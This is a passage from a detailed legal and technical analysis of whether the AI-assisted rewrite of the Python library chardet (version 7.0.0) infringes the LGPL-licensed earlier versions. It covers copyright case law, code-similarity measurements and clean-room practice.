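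All this depends on a comparison that one side of the dispute prepared. In Altai, the trial judge appointed Randall Davis of MIT as the court's own expert to analyse both programs. A court would probably want the same for chardet, because a table like this describes whole components and does not show whether any stage of 7.0.0 makes the same small decisions in the same order as its counterpart in 6.0.0. Claude had all of `universaldetector.py` in its context while writing the compatibility code, so an expert would do well to start there.

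### The tables that came over

A few items did pass from the old version to the new one, and filtration does not dispose of all of them equally well.

Both versions contain a map that pairs the names of related encodings, such as ASCII with Windows-1252 and EUC-KR with CP949. Blanchard calls these factual relationships that any encoding library would need. That is persuasive for EUC-KR and CP949, since CP949 is an extension of EUC-KR. It is less persuasive for ASCII and Windows-1252. All ASCII text is also valid UTF-8, so pairing ASCII with Windows-1252 was a choice. But a comment in the old table credits a web standard, and if the choices came from that standard, chardet's authors have no claim to them.

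The era classifications involve more judgement. Blanchard told Claude to match them to those of version 6.0.0, deliberately copying decisions that someone else could have made differently. A court might call the grouping a system, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright, or it might find some original expression in it. Blanchard says he made the decisions alone, and all nine commits to the file are his. If he did, neither finding would help Pilgrim, because Blanchard cannot infringe his own copyright.

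Blanchard counts as his own 14 of the 17 commits to the file that maps languages to encodings. The other three fixed typing errors and type annotations. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist* (1991), the effort spent researching the map does not turn its facts into protected expression. But a selection of facts can be original, and deciding which encodings are worth listing for a language involves some selection. As with the eras, Blanchard's best answer is that he made the selection.

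He argues both that a table is factual, so nobody owns it, and that he wrote it, so he owns it. These defences are less consistent than he suggests. Either would be enough, but the second works only for files with no other significant author.

Compatibility is another reason to keep some of this material, including the 0.20 confidence threshold. It is less relevant to the filtration step than to fair use, the rule that permits some copying of protected material. At filtration, the Second Circuit asked which parts of the older program were dictated by outside factors. A later programmer's wish to match that program does not show that its original author had no choice.

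Even if a court found the encoding map protected, it would still have to weigh the map's importance to the program. In Altai, a few similar parameter lists and macros were not enough to show infringement. The encoding map only changes the name that chardet reports after detection, and a user can get a result without it. A court seems unlikely to hold that the whole of 7.0.0 is a derivative work because of such a map.

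### The public interface

Version 7.0.0 deliberately keeps the old public interface. Programs can still call `detect()`, or create a `UniversalDetector`, reset it and read its result, using the same names and mostly the same parameters.

The main authority on copying an interface is the Supreme Court's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021). To build Android, its software platform for phones, Google copied about 11,500 lines from Java SE, a platform for desktop and laptop computers. The lines named and organised hundreds of tasks, and copying them let programmers call those tasks in the way they already knew. Google wrote its own code to carry the tasks out. A lower court had held that copyright covered the copied lines. The Supreme Court assumed this without deciding it and ruled that Google's copying was fair use.

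Blanchard uses Google v. Oracle as a fallback, arguing that even if something protected survived in 7.0.0, copying it could be fair use. The comparison holds for two of the four fair-use factors. The nature of the material is the same, since much of an interface's value comes from the effort users have put into learning it. The amount is also small. Google copied 11,500 lines, or 0.4 percent of the Java interface and its underlying code, and chardet's interface is far smaller than that.

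The other two factors are less favorable. The Court stressed that Google had used the interface in a new environment, the smartphone, and that Android was not a market substitute for Java SE. Version 7.0.0 is a very close substitute for 6.0.0, since it runs in the same environment, does the same job and reaches users as an update. It is unclear how a court would measure the harm, because the old library was free of charge and its copyright holders lost no sales.

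The decision would not excuse copied detection code either. The Court distinguished declarations from the code that tells a computer how to perform a task, and its reasoning on the nature of the work depends on that distinction. If an expert found a protected part of the old detector in the new one, Blanchard would need a largely new argument for fair use.

He may not need fair use for the interface. SAS Institute, which makes data analysis software, sued a competitor whose product ran programs written for the SAS system. SAS alleged that the competitor had copied the form of the commands users typed and the design of the output, but did not allege that it had copied any code. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal because SAS had not shown which of these elements copyright protects. A claim over a few function names and parameters in a Python library looks weaker.

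### A translation into Lisp

The best-known objection to Blanchard's evidence is Corbet's point that a translated program still derives from the original, however low its similarity score. His example is a version of chardet in Lisp, a programming language that looks very different from Python.

The law supports him on this. Translation is the statute's first example of a derivative work, and the LGPL also mentions it by name. Pilgrim's first version of chardet was itself a port of Mozilla's detector from C++ to Python, and Blanchard says the library inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. A text-matching tool would presumably have found little in common between those two programs either.

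But a Lisp translation of chardet would still have the probers, the group probers above them, the state machines, and the four classes of likelihood, and someone could match each Python file to its counterpart. By Blanchard's account, those parts have no counterparts in 7.0.0. Corbet's example therefore shows that low similarity scores don't prove a rewrite is independent, but it doesn't refute the argument that 7.0.0 has a different architecture.

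Looser adaptations are harder to classify. The statute also covers works that "recast" or "transform" an original, and a film can drop half the chapters of a novel and still be a derivative work. Suppose a developer asked a model to translate a program, then reorganise the translation, then replace its algorithms one by one. Each step would start from the previous one, and no single step would seem to make the program independent of the original.

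In Altai, the courts judged OSCAR 3.5 by what it finally contained, even though it began as a program that was about 30 percent copied and its makers set out to keep as much of the old version as they lawfully could. On that reasoning, 7.0.0 could be free of the LGPL even if Claude had begun with the old source, provided that no protected material survived the changes. The LGPL would still apply to earlier drafts that contained protected code, at least if anyone had distributed them.

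Something like a plot might survive so many changes. The Duke Nukem levels were derivative works because they took the game's story, characters and setting, all of which copyright protects. A detector has no equivalent. Once the probers and the tables are gone, only the old chardet's sequence of checks remains, and that is a method, which copyright does not protect. A thorough rewrite of a program can therefore escape copyright more easily than a thorough rewrite of a novel, whether a person or an AI writes it.

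### Who would have to identify the copying

A lawsuit over structure would depend heavily on who has to prove what. The trial court in the SAS case used a framework from the Eleventh Circuit, under which the copyright holder must first show that the copyright is valid and that the defendant actually copied something. The defendant may then offer evidence that the copied material is unprotected, and must explain why, for example because it is a fact or a standard technique. The copyright holder must then establish precisely which parts are protected. Under this approach, Pilgrim could not succeed by saying that 7.0.0 must contain something of the old code. The Federal Circuit upheld the result, but Judge Newman dissented and called the ruling a "far-reaching change", according to IPWatchdog's *Newman Dissents from CAFC View that SAS Failed to Show Copyrightability* (2023). Another court might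 therefore be easier on a plaintiff.

This gives weight to Richard Fontana's observation that nobody, including Pilgrim, has identified such material. On 6 March Fontana, who works for the Linux company Red Hat, said only that Red Hat would want a consistent approach to such cases. He was writing in a discussion that Beasley (2026) had opened on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution. By 19 March he had looked more closely and was "not persuaded" that the release was a copy or derivative work of the LGPL versions. In the later statement that Willison (2026) quotes, which Fontana said was not legal advice, he added that nobody had put forward a workable alternative theory of how Blanchard had violated the license.

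Meeker, also a specialist in open source licensing, calls this "probably the right legal analysis" on copyright. Neither lawyer has published a comparison of the two programs at every level, as the Altai test would require. Fontana's judgement is based on the evidence so far, and one significant passage found in both code bases could change it.

According to Blanchard, the German attorney Chan-jo Jun told a conference in Berlin that people should look past the text and ask whether the "functionality architecture" is the same. Jun also accepted that a program with a genuinely new architecture could lawfully carry a new license. Although Jun practises under a different legal system, his question is close to the one a US court would ask about structure. Pilgrim did not address that question in his objection. He relied on the maintainers' exposure to the old code and named no function, table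 or arrangement of modules that 7.0.0 had kept.

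## What the code-similarity measurements show

Blanchard's best-known evidence is a set of scores from three tools he ran on releases of chardet from 1.0 to 7.0.0. JPlag and Copydetect look for matching passages of code, and git blame traces each line to the commit that introduced it. The scores are good evidence that 7.0.0 contains no long passages copied from the old library, including passages with the names changed, but they are poor evidence about structure because none of the tools compares how two programs are organised as a whole.

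### How JPlag works

Researchers in Karlsruhe developed JPlag in 1996 to catch students who copied each other's programming exercises. It first converts each program into a string of tokens, which are labels for building blocks such as "assignment" or "start of a loop". Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen give a Java example in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*. A loop that reads characters and adds one to `count` each time becomes four tokens: a call, the start of a loop, an assignment and the end of the loop. This conversion discards layout, comments and names, so renaming `count` to `total` doesn't change the tokens.

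JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, marks it as matched, and repeats the search among the remaining tokens. It ignores runs below a minimum length, since short runs often match by chance. Blanchard used version 6.3.0, in which the default minimum for Python is 12 tokens.

In the developers' own tests, JPlag reliably detected more than 90 percent of 77 plagiarised programs. Many came from volunteers whom the developers asked to behave like cheating students, and most of the volunteers spent 7 to 40 minutes on the task. According to JPlag's documentation, expert witnesses have also used it successfully in intellectual property cases.

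### Three matches and two misses

Comparing 6.0.0 with 7.0.0, JPlag gave an average similarity of 0.04 percent and a maximum of 1.30 percent. (Blanchard's first reply to Pilgrim gave the maximum as 1.29.) The scores come from three matches with a total of 47 tokens:

- 18 tokens of import statements, which import different things in the two versions
- 15 tokens that set up the command-line tool with Python's standard module for the purpose
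- 14 tokens where a list of language codes in the new version happens to resemble a series of variables set to `False` in the old one

Blanchard prints all of these passages side by side, and none of them looks copied. But he goes too far in calling them the entire overlap, because both versions also contain the map of related encoding names and the check that counts null bytes. Blanchard considers these two overlaps more substantive. Copydetect found both, while JPlag missed them and flagged only boilerplate and coincidence.

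The scores between other releases give a sense of scale:

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

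Blanchard compared 17 pairs of consecutive releases before 7.0.0, and 15 of them have a JPlag average between 82 and 99 percent. One exception is the step from 2.3.0 to 3.0.0, at 37 percent. He attributes the drop to new naming conventions, an added language result and support for Turkish, but JPlag discards names, so the naming conventions can't explain much of it. Nobody doubts that 3.0.0 was a modified version of 2.3.0, so ordinary maintenance by people was enough to bring a derivative work's similarity score that low.

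### Why the maximum is more informative than the average

The other exception, from 5.2.0 to 6.0.0, has an average of 3.30 percent and a maximum of 80.05 percent. The gap comes from the way JPlag calculates the two figures. If $m$ is the number of matched tokens and $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the lengths of the two programs in tokens, then

$$\text{average} = \frac{2m}{|A|+|B|}, \qquad \text{maximum} = \frac{m}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

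Prechelt and colleagues give the first formula. The second follows from an older JPlag help page, which defines the maximum as the larger of the two programs' coverages, where coverage is the share of a program that the matches make up. Because the matches have the same length in both programs, the smaller program always has the larger coverage.

Applied to the rewrite, the maximum gives the size of 7.0.0, and the average then gives the size of 6.0.0:

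$$\frac{47}{0.0130} \approx 3{,}600 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 \times 47}{0.0004} - 3{,}600 \approx 231{,}000$$

The second figure is rough, because any count between about 205,000 and 265,000 tokens would give an average that rounds to 0.04 percent. The first is more reliable, and the comparison with version 1.0 supports it. That comparison found one 15-token match, which by the same formulas implies about 2,300 tokens in 1.0 and 3,700 in 7.0.0.

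The help page instead defines the average as the mean of the two coverages. For the rewrite, one coverage is 1.30 percent and the other is close to zero, so the mean would be about 0.66 percent, not the published 0.04. Blanchard's figures must therefore follow the paper's formula.

So 6.0.0 had roughly 64 times as many tokens as 7.0.0. At 7.0.0's density of about 0.9 tokens per line, the 10,600 handwritten lines of 6.0.0 would account for fewer than 10,000 of its tokens. Nearly all the rest must come from the 282,800 lines of generated language models, which enlarge the denominator of the average whether or not anyone copied anything. Without the models, the same 47 matched tokens would give an average of about 0.7 percent.

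The average similarity can be misleading, as the step from 5.2.0 to 6.0.0 shows. The formulas imply that 5.2.0 had about 4,900 tokens and that about 3,900 reappeared in 6.0.0. The old detection code was still there, as Blanchard points out, but the average fell to 3.30 percent because 6.0.0 added so much other material. Anyone who saw only that average might have taken 6.0.0 for an independent program. For the 7.0 rewrite, the maximum of 1.30 percent is the better figure to quote, and it is still very low.

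### Copydetect

Copydetect compares files using fingerprints, as does MOSS, a detector that many universities use. Copydetect replaces variable names with V and function names with F, then converts every fixed-length run of the resulting text into a number called a hash. Keeping every hash would be wasteful, so a method called winnowing slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest one at each position. With a window of four, for example, the hashes 8, 5, 19, 12, 3, 15 leave 5 and 3 as fingerprints. Two files match where they share fingerprints.

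Two settings control Copydetect's sensitivity. It ignores shared passages shorter than the noise threshold and is certain to find any that are at least as long as the guarantee threshold. The PyPI description of an early release gives these thresholds as 25 and 30 characters, which makes the window six hashes long.

Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the average similarity was 3.30 percent and the maximum was 59.21 percent. The maximum was for `__main__.py`, a three-line file that starts the command-line tool and looks much the same in any Python package. The next highest score was 25 percent for `languages.py`, one of the files Blanchard had told Claude to consult. He attributes that match to a common way of declaring data classes and to the names of encodings.

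Two old files, `utf1632prober.py` and `universaldetector.py`, each scored 10 percent against the new `detector.py`. The match with `utf1632prober.py` consists of routine set-up code. The match with `universaldetector.py` consists of the public interface, the null-byte check and the map of encoding names.

The change in which files match may be better evidence than the average similarity. Between older releases, the most similar files were the probers, state machines and frequency tables, often at 100 percent. Of these, only `utf1632prober.py` is among the top five for 7.0.0, at 10 percent. But a missing match is limited evidence against copying, since Copydetect's documentation warns that the tool may not catch people who deliberately evade it.

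### Git blame

The git blame command finds the last commit that changed each line of a file. Blanchard used it to count how many of Pilgrim's lines remained in each version. All 7,188 were present in version 1.0, 1,207 remained in 6.0.0, and none remained in 7.0.0.

For the new version he also turned on Git's most thorough search for copies, the option `-C` given three times. According to Git's documentation, this looks for lines copied from other files in any commit. By default, at least 40 letters and digits must match before Git links a passage to its source.

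This is the weakest of the three tests. Git compares the text as written, so renaming one variable makes a line count as new. It also attributes each line to whoever committed it, so it lists all 3,931 lines of 7.0.0 as Blanchard's, although Claude wrote them. His observation that 510 of the 567 lines in the old `universaldetector.py` are his has the same limitation, because git also lists someone who only reformats a line as its author.

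The copy search also depends on which commits git can reach. The rewrite began in an empty repository, and Pilgrim's earliest commits had disappeared when he deleted his accounts. Blanchard has since restored them in a separate branch and published references that join the histories, so anyone can now repeat the search. He doesn't explain in his post how he connected the old and new code for his original search.

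Blanchard describes the three measures as independent. They use different methods, but all of them test for surviving passages of code, so their agreement adds little evidence about structure.

### What a low score can miss

Suppose a program loops over a list of probers and keeps track of the one with the highest confidence so far. A model could replace the loop with one call to Python's `max` function. The new code would apply the same rule to the same objects but share few tokens with the old. If the model did this throughout a program, the result could keep the same components, with the same division of work between them, and still have a similarity score close to zero.

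JPlag can also miss short copied passages. Its default setting for Python ignores runs of 11 or fewer matching tokens, so extra statements inserted at the right intervals can hide a long copied function. JPlag has an option that merges neighbouring matches to counter this, but Blanchard doesn't mention using it. A translation into another programming language is even harder to detect, because JPlag converts each language to tokens separately and was not built to compare a Python program with, say, Corbet's imagined Lisp version.

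None of this is evidence that Claude disguised anything. But the scores support Blanchard only on literal copying, including copying with changed names, so his case for a new architecture has to rest on his description of the two designs.

### Tests on code that models have rewritten

Weaknesses in these tools were known before the chardet dispute. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes programs that pad and rearrange code until detectors such as MOSS no longer flag it. To make detectors more tolerant, Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) borrowed sequence-alignment techniques from bioinformatics, so that tokens can match when they are similar but not identical. Most of this research concerned student exercises or single functions, but two studies from November 2026 tested whole projects.

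Moumoula and colleagues had coding agents produce 69 rewrites of six copyleft Python projects, with the original code open in the agent's workspace. For 54 of these, the prompt asked for a completely new architecture. The median JPlag score for those 54 was 12.6 percent, and six scored below 5 percent. Most still worked as far as the tests could show, with 46 passing a fixed set of five or six checks.

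The same instructions produced very different scores from one run to the next. On a project called Algo, three runs with the same Claude model scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 percent. In every combination of project and agent, at least one of three runs scored below 18 percent. Someone who wants a low score can therefore run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring result. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this, and his transcripts describe a single rewrite, but a score alone could not rule it out.

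The researchers compared rewrites of different projects with each other to see how JPlag scores unrelated code. The median similarity was 3.0 percent and the highest was 10.5 percent. Of the 54 rewrites, 22 also scored 10.5 percent or lower against their own originals. The researchers therefore concluded that chardet's 1.29 percent is consistent with either an independent program or a rewrite made with access to the source.

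That conclusion is right, but it leaves out a point in Blanchard's favor. The study scored rewrites by the mean of the two coverages. For chardet that mean is about 0.66 percent, and even its maximum is below 1.8 percent, the lowest score among the study's 69 rewrites. But the gap is only about one percentage point, and most of the projects were applications that rely heavily on machine-learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms. The gap is therefore not a sound basis for inferring that Claude worked without the old source.

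The researchers also looked for traces that might survive a rewrite, such as imported libraries, distinctive strings and numerical constants. The rewrites shared far more of these with the originals than unrelated projects did, but so did new programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same tasks without copying the originals. On the main measure, the new programs contained 49.7 percent of the original's distinctive details, and the rewrites contained 44.5 percent. The comparison is imperfect because that researcher had read the originals and wrote only one program per project, but it suggests that many details shared by two encoding detectors would come from the task rather than from copying.

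In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to Blanchard's intended process. An agent turned each project into specifications and tests, then built a new version from them without access to the source. The researchers used 1,128 pairs of projects to test how well detectors distinguished pairs with a common source from pairs without one. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a related pair above an unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

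UniXcoder, a neural model, scored 0.66, the highest of any detector that could handle all the data. Simple comparisons of words and characters did no better than guessing. The test did not include JPlag or Copydetect, but two other token-matching tools scored 0.50 and 0.54 on the projects they could read. Some rewrites were in a different programming language from the original, which made the task harder. When both versions were in Java, UniXcoder scored 0.83.

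In a test with 20 candidates, UniXcoder also ranked the true source of a rewrite first 22 percent of the time. When the researchers also required the source to score higher than independent programs in the same field had scored, the success rate fell to 1 percent, so even the closest match may not be similar enough to show where a rewrite came from.

Hu and colleagues call all their rewrites "derived" because an agent made each one from an existing project. Copyright law uses the word more narrowly, so even a detector that always identified the source could not determine whether the new program infringed.

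### What a better test would include

Blanchard's figures lack a score for a detector that someone else wrote, which is their most obvious gap. charset-normalizer is a convenient choice because it is also written in Python. If it scores about 1 percent against chardet 6.0.0, then 1.30 percent is roughly what to expect from two separate detectors. Comparing charset-normalizer with 7.0.0 would give a less useful baseline because Tahri complains that chardet 7 borrowed his ideas, though JPlag would probably miss borrowed ideas anyway. Detectors in other languages, such as chardetng, would need a comparison of their structure by hand.

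Deliberate copying would provide a second baseline. A researcher could give a model the source of 6.0.0, ask it to keep the design but rewrite every function, and score the result. Another test could have the model translate the code from Python to Rust and back. Each test would need several runs, with all the scores published, because one run's score is a poor guide to the next. If these deliberate paraphrases also scored around 1 percent, JPlag could not distinguish chardet 7.0.0 from a disguised copy. If they all scored 20 percent or more, Blanchard's result would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

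The comparison should leave out the generated language models and include version 5.2.0, the last one released before Anthropic trained the AI model. Blanchard did not compare 5.2.0 directly with 7.0.0, but this may not matter much, since about 80 percent of 5.2.0 was still in 6.0.0, as measured by JPlag.

Whole-project scores can also hide a problem in one small part. The compatibility code that Claude wrote with `universaldetector.py` in its context should be compared separately with that file, with a lower minimum match length and a person checking each result.

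## A maintainer who knew the old code, and the clean-room defense

If a closer comparison found a matching passage in the two versions, a court would ask how it got into the new one. Blanchard worked on the old code for more than a decade, so he could hardly call the match a coincidence. His exposure to that code would help a copyright holder prove that he or Claude copied something, but the holder would still have to show that the copied material was protected. Blanchard's knowledge of the old code cannot make the new version infringe if the two share no protected expression.

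### How a court infers copying

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a jury verdict that cleared "Stairway to Heaven" of copying "Taurus", a song by Randy Wolfe of the band Spirit. The court explained that a copyright holder must prove both that the defendant actually copied from the earlier work and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Lawyers often confuse these two requirements.

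A witness or a log can prove copying directly. Without such evidence, the copyright holder can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that point to copying. Even similarities in unprotected material count at this stage. For example, copyright would not protect a wrong entry in a table of encodings, but if the same wrong entry appeared in two detectors, a court could reasonably suspect that one programmer had copied it from the other.

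Independent creation is a complete defense to copyright infringement. The trial judge in the Led Zeppelin case told the jury that if two people create works independently, neither infringes, no matter how similar the works are.

A plaintiff in the chardet dispute could easily prove some copying. Blanchard admits access, and his transcripts show him telling Claude to match the era classifications of version 6.0.0, which is direct evidence that those were copied. He cannot claim to have created those classifications independently and has to rely on his other defenses. Nobody has produced direct evidence that he or Claude copied the detection engine, but he would struggle to prove that he designed it independently of a program he knew so well. His stronger argument is that the two engines share no protected expression.

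### Why exposure is not decisive

Pilgrim called the rewrite "irrelevant" because the maintainers had ample exposure to the old code. The closest US legal doctrine to this argument was the inverse ratio rule, which the Ninth Circuit adopted in 1977. Under that rule, a copyright holder with strong evidence of access could win with weaker evidence of similarity.

The Ninth Circuit abolished the inverse ratio rule in *Skidmore*. Jimmy Page, Led Zeppelin's guitarist, admitted at trial that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it, though he denied knowing the song. The jury found that he and the singer Robert Plant had had access to "Taurus", but that "Stairway to Heaven" was not similar to that song's original elements. Wolfe's side argued on appeal that the trial judge should have told the jury about the rule. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the verdict.

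The judges reasoned that complete access without any similarity should never lead to liability, and that nobody could say how much similarity a given degree of access was supposed to replace. They added that streaming services make access easy to prove, so the rule gave popular works stronger protection for no good reason. The Second, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already rejected the rule, leaving only the Sixth in favor. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

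The judges' worry about popular works applies to chardet, a widely used library whose source code anyone can read. If seeing the code were enough to prove copying, nobody who had worked on chardet could write another encoding detector under a different license. Even the judges in the 1977 case said that no amount of access could prove copying if the works had no similarities.

Pilgrim does have a point, because access can still be circumstantial evidence of copying. A programmer who had never seen chardet could explain a suspicious match as a coincidence, and a court might well believe it. Blanchard would have to show that the matching material was unprotected, that he had written it himself, or that fair use covered it.

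### What a clean room is for

A clean room is a way to prepare that explanation in advance. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a draft by a group of trade-secret lawyers, calls the people who write the specification the "dirty team" and the people who build the new product from it the "clean team". A monitor may check everything that passes between the two teams.

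The draft states that trade secret law does not generally require a clean room, and that a company may be able to prove independent development without one. The Copyright Act does not require one either, so Blanchard was right to tell Pilgrim that a clean room is a means to an end.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, who is known as antirez, makes the same point about AI rewrites. He calls a clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation" and says that programmers may read source code to learn a program's ideas and behavior. He is right on both counts, but he underrates the protection a clean room can give. If a new function closely matches protected code in an older program, a programmer who wrote it in a clean room has a complete defense, while one who had studied the original may be liable. Programmers need that defense less when the new program has little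 in common with the old one.

The history antirez cites also supports his argument less than he suggests. Richard Stallman asked the programmers of GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system, to work from specifications and the behaviour of the Unix tools, and to make their own versions recognisably different. Many of them had probably seen Unix source code anyway. Linus Torvalds knew the source of Minix, a small Unix-like system, when he wrote Linux. Minix's author, Andrew Tanenbaum, criticised the architecture of Linux but did not accuse Torvalds of infringement. This history is good evidence of what programmers considered fair at the time, but the lack of an accusation from Tanenbaum is little evidence of how a court would have ruled.

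The GNU project's coding standards tell contributors not to consult Unix source code while working on GNU. A contributor who vaguely remembers how a Unix program works inside may still write a replacement, but should try to organise it differently, so that the details of the original become irrelevant. Blanchard did organise his rewrite differently, replacing the probers with a sequence of stages. But he remembered the old code far more than vaguely, and he let Claude consult some of it.

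Meeker doubts that a clean-room rewrite is often a worthwhile way to escape copyleft. The result is effectively a fork, a separate version of the project that its owner must maintain. That usually costs more than complying with the license, and users may not trust the fork. Blanchard avoided much of this problem because he already maintained chardet and released the rewrite as its next version.

### The IBM PC clones

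Blanchard writes that courts have "upheld" clean-room programs with far more overlap than his, and gives the clones of the IBM PC's BIOS as his example. The BIOS is the built-in program that starts the computer and connects other software to devices such as the keyboard and disks. Other manufacturers needed a compatible BIOS to run software written for IBM's machine. IBM had published its BIOS source code in a technical manual, so IBM could plausibly claim that any competitor's programmers had read it.

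Compaq dealt with this in 1982 with two teams, in what Willison calls the most famous example of a clean room. Phoenix Technologies used a similar procedure and began selling its BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984, which helped make compatible PCs common.

However, no court appears to have ruled that either the Compaq or the Phoenix BIOS was lawful, so "upheld" is the wrong word for them. IBM sued two other manufacturers, Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer, for allegedly copying its BIOS. Both settled in 1984 and agreed to stop using the disputed code. The Compaq and Phoenix versions survived commercially, and IBM's decision not to sue over them suggests that it expected to lose, but they set no precedent. Blanchard also gives no measurements to support his claim that they overlapped with the original far more than chardet 7.0.0 does with its own.

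Altai would have been a better example, because it won in court on a version that a separate group of programmers had rewritten. Even there, the courts assumed that Altai still had access to the original code, so the separation did not decide the case.

### The clean room in NEC v. Intel

NEC v. Intel was a dispute over whether NEC had copied Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out the instructions programmers use. NEC had designed two processors, the V20 and V30, to run software written for Intel's 8088 and 8086. Intel made no claim over the instruction set itself, according to an earlier ruling in the case, *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986). The instruction set is similar to chardet's public interface in that existing software depends on it.

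NEC had not kept its engineer, Hiroaki Kaneko, away from Intel's microcode, so it could not rely on a clean room in the usual way. During the lawsuit, it set one up as an experiment instead. According to Tech Monitor, an engineer with the appropriate hardware but neither company's microcode wrote a new version. NEC argued that the result was very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If someone who had never seen Intel's microcode produced similar code, the hardware and the need for compatibility could explain the similarities between NEC's and Intel's versions.

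Judge William Gray ruled in February 1989 that copyright protects microcode but that Intel had not proved infringement. He treated the experiment as strong evidence that functional constraints accounted for much of the similarity. An early internal draft of NEC's microcode had been closer to Intel's, but the judge based his decision on the version that NEC sold. He also held that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips ship without a copyright notice, which Tech Monitor considered a comparatively minor point because he had already found no infringement.

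This case helps Blanchard more than the BIOS clones do, because NEC won even though its engineer had seen the original. It also suggests a test that either side could commission. A programmer who has never read chardet could write a detector from the encoding standards and the public interface. If that programmer also counted null bytes to recognise UTF-16 and paired the same encoding names, Blanchard could argue that those matches result from the task. If the programmer's map of related encodings were quite different, Blanchard's explanation for the old map's presence in 7.0.0 would look weaker. The programmer would have to work without a language model, or at least without one trained on chardet.

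### Copying without knowing it

Blanchard could have drawn on his memory of the old code without meaning to, and US law treats unintentional copying as infringement.

The best-known example is Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), about George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" and "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons. Judge Richard Owen found the music of the two songs virtually identical. He accepted that Harrison had not copied deliberately, but had tried various combinations of notes until one pleased him. Owen concluded that it pleased Harrison because he subconsciously remembered that it had worked in the earlier song. He still held Harrison liable, and the Second Circuit upheld that finding in 1983.

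Blanchard's instruction to avoid LGPL code shows good faith, but good faith does not prevent infringement under this rule. The fact that Claude typed the code does not fully resolve the problem either, because Blanchard reviewed that code, and a reviewer can steer a program much as Harrison steered his song. If he rejected unfamiliar solutions and accepted the ones that felt right, he could have brought back some of the old code's structure without asking for it. The transcripts record what he asked Claude to change, so they should show whether this happened.

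The Harrison case is less threatening than it first appears. Subconscious copying removes the need to prove intent, but the copyright holder must still prove similarity, and in Harrison's case the similarity was close. Blanchard says the new architecture moved away from the old one. Much of what he remembered was also his own work, which he is free to reuse. The risk is that he reproduced, in some detail, material by Pilgrim, Mozilla's programmers or other contributors.

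### Copying during development

Copyright can also restrict the copies that a programmer makes while developing a new program. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), the game company Accolade wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console without a license from Sega. Its engineers converted the machine code of Sega's games into a readable form, which required copying it. From this they wrote a manual on how games communicate with the console, then used the manual to write their own games.

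The Ninth Circuit held that such intermediate copying can infringe even if the finished product contains none of the original code. The company won on that issue because its copying was fair use. Accolade had a legitimate reason to study how the console worked, and disassembly was the only way to reach the unprotected ideas in Sega's code.

Sony v. Connectix (2000) extended this reasoning. Connectix made a program that ran PlayStation games on Macintosh computers. Its engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS, ran it while they developed their own software, and disassembled parts of it. The finished product contained none of Sony's code. That was only one of several reasons the Ninth Circuit found fair use, though Blanchard says the court did so "because" of it. The judges also found the copying necessary for studying the BIOS's functions, and gave Connectix some credit for letting people play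 the games on a new kind of machine.

Claude's subagents copied `universaldetector.py` when they fetched it from GitHub and placed it in the context. If chardet had been closed-source, Blanchard might have needed fair use to justify that copy. It would then have been hard for him to prove the copy was necessary, because chardet's public documentation covers at least some of what the subagents were looking for.

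The LGPL lets anyone copy and change chardet's source code, and it places no restriction on reading it. The Free Software Foundation includes the freedom to study how a program works among the four freedoms that define free software. Accolade and Connectix needed fair use because they had no permission to copy the code they studied. Blanchard had permission, so his reading of the code was very probably lawful, and *Sega* and *Connectix* are largely irrelevant.

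For the same reason, reading the source should be lawful under antirez's more daring suggestion, which is to give an agent the original code and tell it to treat that code both as a specification and as something to move away from. A developer who works this way gives up any claim to independent creation and has to rely entirely on the differences in the finished program.

The transcript shows that Claude read `universaldetector.py`. If an expert found a distinctive passage from that file in the compatibility code, a court would need little else to find copying. *Connectix* would not help Blanchard defend such a passage, because the finished product in that case contained no Sony code.

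### Whether Claude could separate the two roles

Blanchard describes himself as the specification writer who knew the old code and Claude as the implementer who started from an empty repository. In practice the roles were not separate, because he also supervised the implementation. He wrote the requirements, decided which old files Claude could read, ruled on its requests for access, and reviewed the code. In a conventional clean room, someone who had not written the specification would usually control the implementer's access to the old code.

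The Sedona Conference recognises that a project sometimes needs a person who has seen protected information. It suggests limiting that person to giving high-level guidance, or to approving or rejecting the finished product, and auditing their contributions. It also suggests that each requirement in a specification could cite public information or know-how that the company had already documented. Blanchard's thirteen requirements would mostly pass as high-level guidance, but his directions to read `languages.py` and `create_language_model.py` and his close involvement in every part of the code would not.

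These suggestions are stricter than copyright requires because they also address trade secret law, which protects information itself. Blanchard could lawfully tell Claude every method the old chardet used, and chardet had no trade secrets because its source was public.

Blanchard's process also had an advantage over many human clean rooms. Two teams of engineers in the same company can talk without a monitor knowing. Claude received Blanchard's instructions in writing, and he published the transcripts. If they are complete, an outside expert could still do the monitor's job by checking every message for protected code. That review would show what Blanchard contributed, though it would not make Claude a clean team.

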